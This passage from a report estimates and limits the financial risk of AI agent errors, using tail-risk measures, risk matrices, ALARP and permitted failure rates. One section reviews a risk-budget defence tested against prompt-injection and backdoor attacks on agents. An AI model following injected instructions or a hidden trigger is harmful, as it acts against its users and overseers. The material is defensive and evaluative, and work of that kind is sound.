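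The share of errors that Al Hasan and Biswas graded as severe also can't be applied to customer service, even with a perfect correction for reporting bias. Those errors happened to people who had given an agent access to their code, while the hypothetical customer service agent can't delete code but can send a customer's payment history to a stranger.

The company can find the share it needs in its own logs. If its staff check a random sample of cases and record the cost of every error, including the trivial ones, the figures for frequency and severity will both come from the same agent doing the same work. The estimates will be good for common errors, such as refunds of the wrong amount, but not for rare ones, such as the deletion of a large client's accounts.

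### Losses in money

To compare an agent's risks with its benefits, the company would like a distribution of losses in dollars, showing for example how many errors cost under $100 and how many cost over $1 million. None of these studies provides one. Al Hasan and Biswas identified 48 incidents that caused direct financial loss, about 9% of the total, but they classified these by type and severity level and didn't publish a distribution of the amounts. Their main example is the $2,400 database. An agent could cause larger losses, and a single amount isn't enough to estimate how often they occur.

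Records of cyber incidents, such as data breaches and insurance claims, are an obvious substitute for records of agents' errors. They are most useful for estimating the consequences of a disclosure. If a company's customer list reaches strangers, the company may have to notify the customers, pay lawyers and answer complaints, whether a thief or an agent caused the leak. The cost of restoring a deleted database also depends more on the database than on who deleted it.

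These records can't show how often agents make mistakes. Breach records could overstate the harm from an accidental disclosure, because a thief looks for valuable data and intends to use it, while an agent may send the same file to someone who deletes it unread. They could also understate the harm from deletion, because criminals who lock a company's files often want to sell back access, while files an agent has erased can't be bought back. The records also leave out errors that aren't cyber incidents, such as a mistaken refund to a customer.

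Cyber records have reporting bias too. Kumar and colleagues note that the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breaches, carries a warning that legal requirements skew which cases it contains. Laws often require companies to disclose the loss of personal data but not the deletion of their own records. Insurance claims leave out losses too small to claim and losses at uninsured companies. A company that took its average loss from such data would probably overestimate the cost of a typical error, much as it would with the GitHub reports.

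The hypothetical company could instead build its estimates from its own figures and check them against cyber records. Suppose it has 40,000 customers and expects a leak of the whole list to cost $50 per customer, mostly for notification, legal advice and lost business, or $2 million in total. If breach records suggest the cost is closer to $200 per customer, the total rises to $8 million. If the true cost is $25, the total falls to $1 million.

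All three totals fall in the company's Catastrophic class, which starts at $1 million, so the eightfold range in estimated cost doesn't affect the grade. The range matters more when the company compares the leak with other risks. At one leak in 50 years, the average annual cost would be $20,000 on the lowest estimate and $160,000 on the highest.

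## Choosing a measure that registers rare large losses

Once the hypothetical company has rough costs for its agent's mistakes, it can compare versions of the agent and set limits on them. Both tasks require it to summarize many possible losses in one or two numbers, and one common choice of number would lead it to pick the more dangerous version.

Suppose the company knows every loss from versions A and B. Each gets 1% of its 250,000 cases wrong. Version A's errors cost $20 each, while version B's cost $10 each, except for one deletion a year that costs $2 million. The table shows six measures of L, the loss in a single case.

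| Measure | Formula | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E[L], the sum of each loss times its probability | $0.20 | $8.10 |
| Exceedance probability for $1 million | P(L ≥ $1,000,000) | 0 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Value at risk (VaR) at 99.5% | The smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.995 | $20 | $10 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99.5% | The average of L over the worst 0.5% of cases | $20 | $1,610 |
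| Spectral measure | A weighted average of L, with larger weights on worse cases | $20 | $7,994 |
| Maximum loss | The largest possible L | $20 | $2,000,000 |

If the company knows about the deletion, version B scores as more dangerous on every measure except VaR, even expected loss. But if CVaR were calculated from the 500-case trial alone, it would be $10 for version B and $20 for version A.

### Thresholds and maximums

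An exceedance probability is the chance of losing at least a stated amount, or threshold, so it is one point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. The result depends on the threshold: version A looks far worse than version B at $15, and the reverse is true only above $20. The company should therefore choose the threshold before it sees the results and base it on a relevant amount, such as the largest loss it could pay from its reserves.

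An exceedance probability also doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the threshold. The probability would still be 1 in 250,000 if a deletion cost $200 million.

Maximum loss has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how often losses occur. If version B deleted the client's accounts once a century instead of once a year, its maximum loss would still be $2 million. The measure is useful when the company knows what its systems allow the agent to do but has no idea how often the agent will fail. The company has to calculate maximum loss from enforced limits, as it did for refunds, because future losses could be larger than any in the log.

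### Why VaR ranks version B as safer

To find VaR at 99.5%, the company can sort a year's cases by cost and take the worst 0.5%, which is 1,250 cases. VaR is the smallest loss among them. For version A, all 1,250 cost $20 each, so VaR is $20. For version B, one costs $2 million and the other 1,249 cost $10 each, so VaR is $10.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that it is odd to measure risk by the "minimum loss" in the worst cases, as VaR does, when the danger lies in the larger losses. Version B's VaR would still be $10 if the deletion cost $2 billion instead of $2 million. Changing the confidence level slightly doesn't help. At 99%, both versions have a VaR of zero, and version B's VaR jumps to $2 million only at levels above 99.9996%.

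The unit over which VaR is measured matters as much as the confidence level. If the deletions occur independently and average one a year, VaR at 99.5% for a year's losses is about $8 million for version B and $53,000 for version A. The ranking is now correct because most years include at least one deletion, although very few cases do. If the deletion happened only once in 1,000 years, annual VaR would miss it too. A company reading a VaR figure in a vendor's report should therefore ask whether it applies to a case, a day or a year.

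VaR has another fault, which appears when a company adds up the risks of several agents. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For losses, they amount to the following:

- If one agent loses at least as much as another in every scenario, its measure is at least as high.
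- Doubling every loss doubles the measure.
- Adding a certain cost of $5 to every outcome adds $5 to the measure.
- The measure for two sets of losses combined is no higher than the sum of their separate measures.

The last property is subadditivity, which VaR lacks. Suppose two departments each run an agent, and each agent independently has a 0.4% chance of losing $100,000 in a month. Each agent's monthly VaR at 99.5% is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 0.5%. But the chance that at least one of them loses $100,000 is about 0.8%, so their combined VaR is $100,000. A manager who added up the departments' figures would report a total of zero. A department could also reduce its reported VaR to zero by dividing one agent's work between two.

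CVaR avoids this. Each agent's CVaR at 99.5% is $80,000, and for both together it is about $100,000, well below the sum of $160,000.

Coherence is a modest standard, since even expected loss meets it while giving no extra weight to large losses. The doubling property is also questionable for a small company, which might survive a $1 million loss but close after a $2 million one. Subadditivity concerns losses that add up, so it doesn't mean that connecting two agents is safe. The connection can create a failure that neither agent could have had alone.

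### Calculating CVaR

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines CVaR as the average of the losses above VaR and assumes that losses vary smoothly. They don't in version B, where 2,499 errors cost exactly $10 each, so neither reading of "above VaR" selects the worst 0.5% of cases. If it means more than $10, only the deletion counts and the average is $2 million. If it means $10 or more, all 2,500 errors count and the average is $810.

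Acerbi and Tasche's definition takes exactly the required share, even if that means including only some of the cases with the same cost:

CVaR = (1 × $2,000,000 + 1,249 × $10) / 1,250 ≈ $1,610

They call this measure expected shortfall, and the names still cause confusion. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses "CVaR" for the version that gives $810 and is not always coherent. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends CVaR coherently to lumpy losses, and this report uses the term in that sense. A company that buys software to calculate CVaR should test it on a small example like version B, since the possible answers differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

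Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to calculate CVaR without knowing VaR first. It involves trying different values of an amount a and taking the lowest result:

CVaR = minimum over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / 0.005 }

The formula can be read as the company setting aside *a* dollars for every case and multiplying any loss beyond that amount by 200. For version B, the result is $1,620 when *a* is zero, $1,610 when *a* is $10 and $1,620 when *a* is $20. The lowest result is CVaR, and the *a* that produces it is VaR.

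The formula is useful for design because it turns finding the lowest CVaR into a standard optimization problem. With a list of scenarios and their costs, the company could use a computer to compare many combinations of refund limits and staffing, though gaps or errors in the list would make the result less reliable.

### What CVaR adds to the average

CVaR sometimes adds nothing to expected loss. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove this for results with a known best outcome, which for an agent is a loss of zero. If the share of cases with any loss is smaller than the share that CVaR averages, then

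CVaR = expected loss / share averaged

For example, CVaR at 95% averages the worst 5% of cases. Only 1% of the company's cases go wrong, so the worst 5% contains every error plus many cases without one. CVaR at 95% is therefore $4 for version A and $162 for version B, exactly 20 times each version's expected loss, so it compares the two versions just as expected loss does.

Bourigault and colleagues tested language models that review answers to financial questions, comparing ways of dividing a fixed number of test queries among the steps of the review. Where errors were rarer than the tail level, a division designed for CVaR was no better than one designed for the average, and often worse.

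The next table shows where CVaR does add something, by comparing version B with two other invented agents that have the same expected loss. Version C makes 2,500 errors a year that cost $810 each. Version D is the agent from the earlier example, which wastes $8.10 on every case.

| Measure | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $8.10 | $8.10 | $8.10 |
| CVaR at 95% | $162 | $162 | $8.10 |
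| CVaR at 99.5% | $1,610 | $810 | $8.10 |
| Spectral measure | $7,994 | $810 | $8.10 |
| Maximum loss | $2,000,000 | $810 | $8.10 |

CVaR at 95% distinguishes steady waste from occasional errors, but it is almost the same for one $2 million deletion as for 2,500 errors of $810. CVaR at 99.5% differs between the two, because the worst 0.5% of cases includes only half of version C's errors. A company that wants CVaR to reflect the size of its agent's errors should therefore average a smaller share of cases than the share that go wrong, and raise the level as the agent makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, all the errors would fall within the worst 0.5% of cases, so CVaR at 99.5% would be a fixed multiple of the mean.

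No single CVaR level suits every use. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue this for training in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, where developers use CVaR to reduce a model's worst responses. They suggest averaging a small share of responses for medical advice and a larger share for casual conversation, and they trained a single model whose level the user can adjust. Their losses are scores for harmful text, so the company can't copy a level from their work.

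### Giving the worst losses more weight

CVaR gives every dollar of loss within its chosen tail the same weight. Version B's CVaR at 99.5% would still be $1,610 if all 1,250 of the worst cases cost $1,610 each, which many companies would find much easier to manage than a single loss of $2 million. *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function* (2011) raises a similar objection to both VaR and CVaR, that they don't reflect risk aversion in the traditional sense.

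A spectral risk measure addresses it by letting the weight rise with the loss. The company sorts the cases from cheapest to costliest, assigns each a weight according to its rank u (from 0 to 1), and takes the weighted average:

spectral measure = ∫ φ(u) × VaRᵤ du, for u from 0 to 1

Acerbi proved that such a measure is coherent exactly when the weights φ are never negative, average 1 and never fall as losses get worse. Expected loss gives every case a weight of 1. CVaR at 99.5% gives a weight of 200 to the worst 0.5% and zero to the rest. VaR fails the last condition because it puts all its weight on one rank and none on worse losses.

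*Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) uses weights that depend on one number, R, which expresses how averse the user is to risk:

φ(u) = R × e^(−R(1 − u)) / (1 − e^(−R))

The two tables above use R = 1,000, which gives the worst case a weight of 1,000, a case at the 99.9th percentile about 370, and one at the 99.5th percentile about 7. The weights fall gradually. The measure is nearly ten times as large for version B as for version C.

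R is hard to choose. Changing it to 100 lowers version B's figure from $7,994 to $806. Acerbi accepts that financial arguments alone don't favor any particular weights and regards the weights as expressing the investor's own attitude to risk. That may be acceptable when the investor bears the loss, but a leak would also harm the company's customers, who haven't been asked about their attitude to risk. For most companies, CVaR at two or three levels would be easier to explain and would provide much the same information.

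The most extreme measure puts all the weight on the worst outcome, so it equals the maximum loss. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* classifies it as a coherent risk measure.

### Losses with an infinite average

So far, the worst loss has had a known size. For some kinds of harm, such as a leak of customer data, there may always be a larger possible loss, and the average may then depend on losses that nobody has seen. A common model for this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss falls as a power of its size:

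P(L > x) = (m / x)^α, for x of at least m

Here L is the loss from one incident, m is the smallest loss, and α is the tail exponent. A lower α makes very large losses more common. If m is $1,000 and α is 1, one incident in 10 costs more than $10,000, one in 100 costs more than $100,000, and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 million.

The average of a Pareto distribution is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The exponent α determines how much losses of different sizes contribute to the average. With an exponent of 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are a tenth as common as those between $1,000 and $10,000, but ten times as large, so each tenfold range contributes the same amount, about $2,300. Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the average is infinite. With an exponent of 2, each range contributes a tenth as much as the one before, and the contributions add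 up to $2,000.

If the average loss is infinite, each loss is still finite, but the average in the company's records never settles. It may look stable for months, then jump after one large loss.

When the exponent is just above 1, the average exists, but samples usually underestimate it. With an exponent of 1.1, the true average is $11,000. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 incidents, far more than most companies would have. There is a 50% chance that none of them cost more than about $745,000, yet losses above that size account for 52% of the true average. Without those losses, the average in the records would be about $5,300, less than half the correct figure. A few companies would have one enormous loss in their records and would greatly overestimate the average.

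CVaR doesn't solve this problem, because it is also an average. With an exponent of 1 or below, CVaR is infinite at every level. With an exponent of 1.1, losses above $745,000 account for 84% of CVaR at 99.5%, so missing them distorts an estimate of CVaR even more than an estimate of the mean. Coherent spectral measures are also infinite when the mean loss is infinite, because they can't give the worst losses less weight than smaller ones.

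VaR and exceedance probabilities remain finite because they don't depend on the size of the largest losses, a property that is normally a weakness. With an exponent of 1, VaR at 99.5% is $200,000, and the chance that an incident costs more than $1 million is 1 in 1,000.

Acerbi remarks that a spectral measure will always be finite in real risk management. This is true in the sense that no company can lose more money than exists, but a finite figure can still depend almost entirely on the largest possible loss.

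### How a cap changes the average

If something stops every loss at a fixed amount C, the average is finite whatever the exponent. For an exponent of 1, it is

average with a cap = m × (1 + ln(C / m))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the average loss per incident for several exponents and caps, again starting from a smallest loss of $1,000.

| Tail exponent | Cap of $100,000 | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $10 million | No cap |
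|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,990 | $1,999 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1.1 | $4,690 | $5,988 | $7,019 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $5,605 | $7,908 | $10,210 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | $8,559 | $15,905 | $27,548 | Infinite |

The cap hardly matters when the exponent is 2, but when the exponent is 0.8, raising the cap from $100,000 to $10 million more than triples the average. CVaR is more sensitive to the cap than the average is. With an exponent of 1, raising the cap from $1 million to $10 million increases the average by 29% and CVaR at 99.5% by 88%, from about $522,000 to $982,000.

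If an analyst caps the loss just to get a finite answer, the choice of cap therefore largely determines that answer. The cap must reflect an actual limit on the loss, like the payment system's limits on the customer-service agent's refunds. An insurance policy's limit caps only what the insurer pays, and the company bears the rest of the loss. Bankruptcy caps the owners' loss, but not the harm to customers whose data the agent disclosed.

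Nobody has published enough figures on agents' losses to estimate the tail exponent, or even to confirm that the losses follow a power law. The company can still use the table as a check. If its estimate of the average loss changes greatly when it varies the cap or the exponent within a plausible range, it shouldn't base a decision on that estimate.

### A tail-risk budget for a whole task

Researchers have begun to build tail measures into the software that controls agents. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a system that gives each task one risk budget, which all its steps share. It works as follows:

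1. The agent proposes an action, and the system samples 200 outputs that the model might produce for it.
2. The system gives each output a cost score, sorts the scores and takes a weighted average of the highest ones, roughly the worst 5%.
3. It compares this average with what remains of the budget, which starts at 20 and falls by the cost of each completed step.
4. If the average is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the task then stops.
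5. If the average is too high, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After three or so failed attempts, it gives a safe standard response and ends the task.

The shared budget is the most useful idea here. If the hypothetical company checked each refund separately against a $100 limit, ten $90 refunds in one case would all pass. A budget for the whole case would stop the series.

Pan and colleagues describe the measure as spectral, but it is close to plain CVaR at 95% because its weights rise by only about 5% between the cutoff and the worst outcome.

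They tested the system mainly against attackers. Agent Security Bench includes direct injections, which put malicious instructions in the user's request, and indirect ones, which put them in material the agent reads. It also includes backdoors, where a hidden trigger sets off harmful behavior. Its results below are averages over Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

| Test | No defense | With the risk budget |
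|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench: direct injections that succeed | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Agent Security Bench: indirect injections that succeed | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Agent Security Bench: backdoor attacks that succeed | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo with GPT-5.2: attacks that succeed | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench with GPT-5.2: safety score, where higher is better | 0.625 | 0.908 |

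On Agent Security Bench, the agents completed about as many tasks as before when they were not under attack, 63.6% compared with 61.8%. The system needed 2.34 times as much computation, mostly for the sampling. Pan and colleagues state that it improved safety against indirect injections by 70.25% on average, but their table implies that successful attacks fell by about 39%.

These are real improvements, and the system did better than the other defenses on most tests. But it still let through almost half of the direct injections, so the company couldn't assume the system would block them when working out what its agent might do.

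There is weaker evidence that the tail measure made the difference. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary average, direct injections succeeded 78.9% of the time, slightly more than with no defense. But the average of a set of scores is never higher than the average of its worst 5%, so keeping the budget at 20 loosened the limit. A fairer comparison would have tightened the budget until both versions completed the same number of harmless tasks. Removing the spectral weights raised the success rate from 45.2% to 62.5%, which is surprising if the weights differ by only 5%, so that test probably changed something else as well.

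The larger problem for an owner is that Pan and colleagues made up the cost scores. Rules first sort each tool call into one of four risk levels, based on words in the tool's name and arguments, and give it a base score of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12. They then multiply the score by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending or 2.2 for an irreversible action, and raise it further for outside recipients and personal information. The final score also depends on a language model's judgment of the risk.

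The rules alone give strange results for the customer-service agent. Reading a record scores 0.4, so 50 harmless lookups would use up the whole budget. A tool named "send_email" counts as critical because its name contains two danger words, and a message to a customer would score at least 38.9, almost twice the budget, regardless of its content. An irreversible deletion at the second-highest level scores 13.2, within the budget, whether the account is dormant or belongs to the client whose loss would cost $2 million. The language model might distinguish the two accounts if the context showed how they differ.

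To check whether errors in the scores matter, Pan and colleagues altered 10% of them at random. Successful attacks rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, though completed tasks fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. However, random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples, whereas a rule that gives every deletion the same score is wrong in the same direction each time. Their plots of reduced tail risk have a related weakness, because they measure risk with the same scores the system uses to block actions.

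They also report that the system wrongly flags 36.68% of harmless cases on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but this figure is exactly the share of tasks the agent failed to complete. By the same calculation, the false-positive rate would be 43.26% for the agent with no defense, which flags nothing. The results therefore don't show how often the system blocks harmless work.

The company could keep the shared budget and replace the scores with its own estimates in dollars. With a budget of $500 per case, the software could delete a dormant account at an estimated cost of $20, but not the large client's accounts. It would have to look up the client's value before each deletion, which is easier than sampling 200 outputs and hoping to detect the danger.

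### Which measure suits which decision

The company doesn't have to use one measure for everything. Each of its decisions calls for different information about losses.

| Decision | Suitable measure | What the company has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent saves more than its mistakes cost | Expected loss | The frequency and cost of every important kind of error, including rare ones |
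| How often it can accept a loss of a certain size | Exceedance probability | The size of loss that would cause serious trouble |
| Which of two versions with similar expected losses is more dangerous | CVaR at several levels, or a spectral measure | The error rate, so that at least one level averages a smaller share of cases |
| How much money to keep in reserve for a bad year | Annual VaR, with CVaR to show how far losses could exceed it | How losses vary from year to year |
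| How tight a permission or spending limit should be | Maximum loss | What its systems enforce |

For refunds, the company uses expected loss to budget for the usual $40 mistakes and maximum loss to check that $80,000 is affordable.

For account deletion and external email, the company uses the probability of losing $1 million or more, the point at which its Catastrophic class begins. It estimates that the worst leak would cost between $1 million and $8 million. An average loss would depend too heavily on which estimate it used, whereas the probability of losing at least $1 million is the same across that range.

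## Turning severity into a permitted failure rate

The company has chosen to judge account deletion by the probability of losing $1 million or more. It still has to set a maximum for that probability and then convert it into a permitted failure rate, the highest frequency of a given failure that it will allow.

### A risk matrix for the customer-service agent

Many organizations start with a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, describes it as a table that maps frequency and severity ratings to a priority level. The company can build one from its four severity classes and five frequency bands.

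| How often the loss occurs | Negligible (under $10,000) | Marginal ($10,000 to $100,000) | Critical ($100,000 to $1 million) | Catastrophic ($1 million or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more times a year | Medium | High | High | High |
| 1 to 10 times a year | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 1 to 10 years | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
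| Less than once in 100 years | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The company won't run the agent with a High risk. It reduces Medium risks as far as is practicable and accepts Low ones.

Each entry has to be a single scenario with its own frequency. If the company entered "mistaken refunds" as one risk, it might combine the frequency of the usual $40 mistake with the $80,000 cost of the worst one, and get a High rating for something that hardly ever happens. The next table lists the two separately, and all its estimates are invented.

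| Scenario | Frequency | Cost each time | Rating | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a large client's accounts | Once a year | $2,000,000 | High | $2,000,000 |
| Emails one customer's details to another | 50 a year | $2,000 | High | $100,000 |
| Emails the customer list to strangers | Once in 50 years | $2,000,000 | Medium | $40,000 |
| Refunds $40 to the wrong customer | 1,000 a year | $40 | Medium | $40,000 |
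| Deletes a dormant account, which staff restore | 20 a year | $20 | Medium | $400 |
| Repeats a wrong refund for 8 hours | Once in 20 years | $80,000 | Low | $4,000 |

The second scenario is High despite its modest cost because the company treats any disclosure of private data as at least Critical.

### Where the ratings mislead

Cox's main criticisms are that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Both happen here. The $40 refunds and the dormant accounts share a cell, although the refunds cost a hundred times as much over a year. The matrix also rates the dormant accounts above the eight-hour refund fault, which costs ten times as much.

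The first problem is hard to avoid. A cell in the middle of the matrix covers a tenfold range of cost and a tenfold range of frequency, so two risks in it can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. Smaller cells would reduce this difference, but the company would then need better estimates to place each risk in the right cell.

Careful design can limit the second problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that a matrix must follow certain principles for its ranking to agree with a numerical one. The company's matrix does fairly well on this. When severity is measured in dollars, every High risk costs at least $100,000 a year on average and every Low risk costs less. But a Medium risk can cost less than a Low one or more than a High one, and half of the agent's scenarios are Medium.

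Standard matrices have the same fault. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes an example from Cox in which applying the US military standard MIL-STD-882C ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. An agent's frequent errors often cause small losses, while its rare errors cause large ones. Cox warned that matrices do worst with this pattern of losses and can then be less useful than choosing at random.

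Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers on the use of matrices in the oil and gas industry and went further, arguing that the faults are inherent in the method. They object, among other things, that ratings depend on arbitrary choices by whoever designs the matrix. If the company moved the boundary between Marginal and Critical from $100,000 to $75,000, the $80,000 refund fault would go from Low to Medium even though the agent had not changed.

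A matrix can also hide an improvement. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people use matrices to show how well a control works. Suppose the company adds a check that reduces the $2 million deletions from one a year to one in ten years. This saves $1.8 million a year on average, but the rating stays High.

Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to direct managers to the largest risks and to prompt discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. In a later article, Talbot replies that critics tend to judge poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them. That is a fair point when data are thin. The company's estimate of one customer-list leak in 50 years is little more than a guess, and writing "$40,000 a year" makes it look like a measurement. But even with better information, a matrix gives the same rating to any two risks in the same cell.

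The company can use the matrix to record its scenarios and pick out those that need more work, but not to set the permitted rate. If it decides that a catastrophic loss is tolerable once in 20 years, that limit falls within a row that runs from once in 10 years to once in 100.

### Tolerable and unacceptable risks

British safety regulators have a more useful way to set limits, based on reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported roadway fell in. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain,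 quotes the judgment in *ALARP "at a glance"*.

Under ALARP, the owner has to take a precaution unless its cost is far out of proportion to the benefit, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any precaution that costs more than it saves. In two extreme examples from HSE, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

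Cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit could justify almost any level of it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore combines cost-benefit analysis with fixed limits that divide risks into three regions.

| Region | Risk of death for one person in a year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | The activity has to change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
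| Tolerable | Between the limits above and below | The owner assesses the risk properly, reduces it until it is ALARP and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1 million | HSE doesn't usually ask for more, but the owner still takes any reasonably practicable precaution |

HSE first set out this approach for nuclear power stations. When it extended the approach to other major industrial risks, it warned that the same limits would not necessarily suit every industry. HSE treats the limits as guidelines, and they rarely affect its decisions because risks in most industries are well below them. Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), only about 1 worker in 13,000 died in an accident in 1999/2000.

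HSE has another limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a political judgment rather than a formula. Government ministers had judged that the risk from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements.

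None of these figures applies to lost records or money, and workplace safety law doesn't require the hypothetical company to follow them. But the company can borrow the method. It first sets a level of risk that it won't exceed for any benefit, then keeps reducing the risk below that level until the next precaution would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth.

### From a tolerable loss to a failure rate

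Suppose the company's directors decide that it could survive a $2 million loss from a wrong deletion, but that they would accept such a loss no more than once in 20 years on average. Like the ministers' decision about Canvey Island, this is a judgment, based here on the company's reserves and on how many clients would leave afterwards.

Whoever agrees to an average of one loss in 20 years should understand that the company can't expect to go 20 years without one. There is about a 5% chance of a loss in any one year and a 39% chance of at least one within ten years.

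Suppose also that the agent deletes 5,000 accounts a year and could hit the large client's accounts by mistake in any of those deletions. The permitted rate is then

permitted rate = tolerable losses a year / actions a year that could cause one = 0.05 / 5,000 = 1 in 100,000

The agent currently makes this mistake once a year, or once in 5,000 deletions, which is 20 times too often.

The requirement needs a stated unit, just as an error rate does. The same limit becomes 1 in 5 million cases when it is spread over all 250,000 cases the agent handles in a year. An engineer who read "1 in 100,000" as a rate per case would allow 50 times as many losses as the directors intended.

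The permitted rate also covers only the severe failure. If 1% of deletions hit a wrong account, or 50 a year, the requirement is that no more than 1 in 1,000 of those errors be catastrophic. The company could meet it without reducing the 1% error rate, for example by making the large client's accounts harder to delete.

If the directors meant their limit to cover every catastrophic loss the agent could cause, they have to divide it between deletions and emails. Suppose they give each half the limit, or one loss in 40 years. The permitted rate for deletions falls to 1 in 200,000. If the agent sends 250,000 emails a year and any of them could leak the customer list, the permitted rate for emails is 1 in 10 million. A requirement that strict is a good reason to make sure that no email can contain the list. The calculations below assume that the company has done this and that the whole limit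 applies to deletions.

### Sharing the requirement with an approval gate

The agent doesn't have to meet the requirement alone. An approval gate is a point at which an action waits for a person or a separate check before software carries it out. If a gate stops 90% of the agent's catastrophic deletions, only one in ten gets through, so the agent may request ten times as many:

agent's permitted rate = tolerable losses a year / (actions a year × share of severe errors the gate misses)

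With the company's figures, the permitted failure rate is 0.05 / (5,000 × 0.1), or 1 in 10,000. The agent would still not meet it, since it makes the mistake once in 5,000 deletions. Even with the gate, the company would lose $2 million about once in ten years.

The calculation assumes that the gate catches 90% of this agent's errors. That is doubtful if the gate is a second language model reading the same conversation, since the two models may make the same mistakes. A gate that looks up the account's value in the billing system is more likely to catch a wrong deletion, because it uses different information.

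If the gate can't detect a share *s* of the agent's severe errors and catches 90% of the rest, it misses *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) of all severe errors. With *s* at 50%, it misses 55%. The table shows how the missed share affects the permitted rate, and what happens if the company ignores the undetectable errors and keeps an agent that fails once in 10,000 deletions.

| Situation | Deletions a year | Severe errors the gate misses | Agent's permitted rate | Average time between losses if the agent's rate is 1 in 10,000 |
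|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 years |
| Independent gate | 5,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 years |
| Gate can't detect half of the agent's errors | 5,000 | 55% | 1 in 55,000 | 3.6 years |
| Independent gate, ten times the volume | 50,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 years |
| Gate can't detect half, ten times the volume | 50,000 | 55% | 1 in 550,000 | 4.4 months |

A gate that shares all of the agent's blind spots adds no protection. The company could easily overlook this, because a gate may catch 90% of all wrong deletions while missing most of the catastrophic ones. The company has to measure the 90% catch rate on errors like those it fears.

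Growth in volume is just as easy to overlook. An agent that met its requirement at 5,000 deletions a year fails it at 50,000, even though its behavior hasn't changed. The company should write the requirement as a number of losses a year and recalculate the permitted rate whenever the volume changes. If the gate is a team of people, growth can weaken it too. If the same staff had to review ten times as many deletions and caught only 70% of the severe errors, the agent's permitted rate would fall to 1 in 300,000.

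### Published thresholds for agents

Little published work applies these methods to AI agents. Anthropic's estimate of "scope X severity" and Dayos's tiers for IT requests, both described earlier, sort uses of agents roughly as a matrix does, but neither includes likelihood.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated trial to live use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. The calculation with the gate uses the same reasoning, since a person who reviews an assistant's work catches some of its errors. But Rabanser and colleagues don't specify the minimum scores or explain how to derive them from a tolerable loss.

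Rabanser and colleagues cite safety integrity levels (SILs) as a model from engineering. The international standard IEC 61508 uses these levels to grade protective equipment, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, by how rarely it fails when needed. They give the limit for the highest level, SIL 4, as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that is the lower end of its range, which runs up to 1 in 10,000. The lowest level, SIL 1, covers probabilities from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10. A gate that misses one severe error in ten would just fall short of SIL 1, so the company's gate is weak by industrial safety standards.

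The levels would be harder to apply to the agent itself. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers design and verify the equipment, so a low failure rate in a test isn't enough to qualify for a level. Engineers can't inspect a language model's reasoning the way they can review the logic of a shut-off valve.

### Deciding whether to add another check

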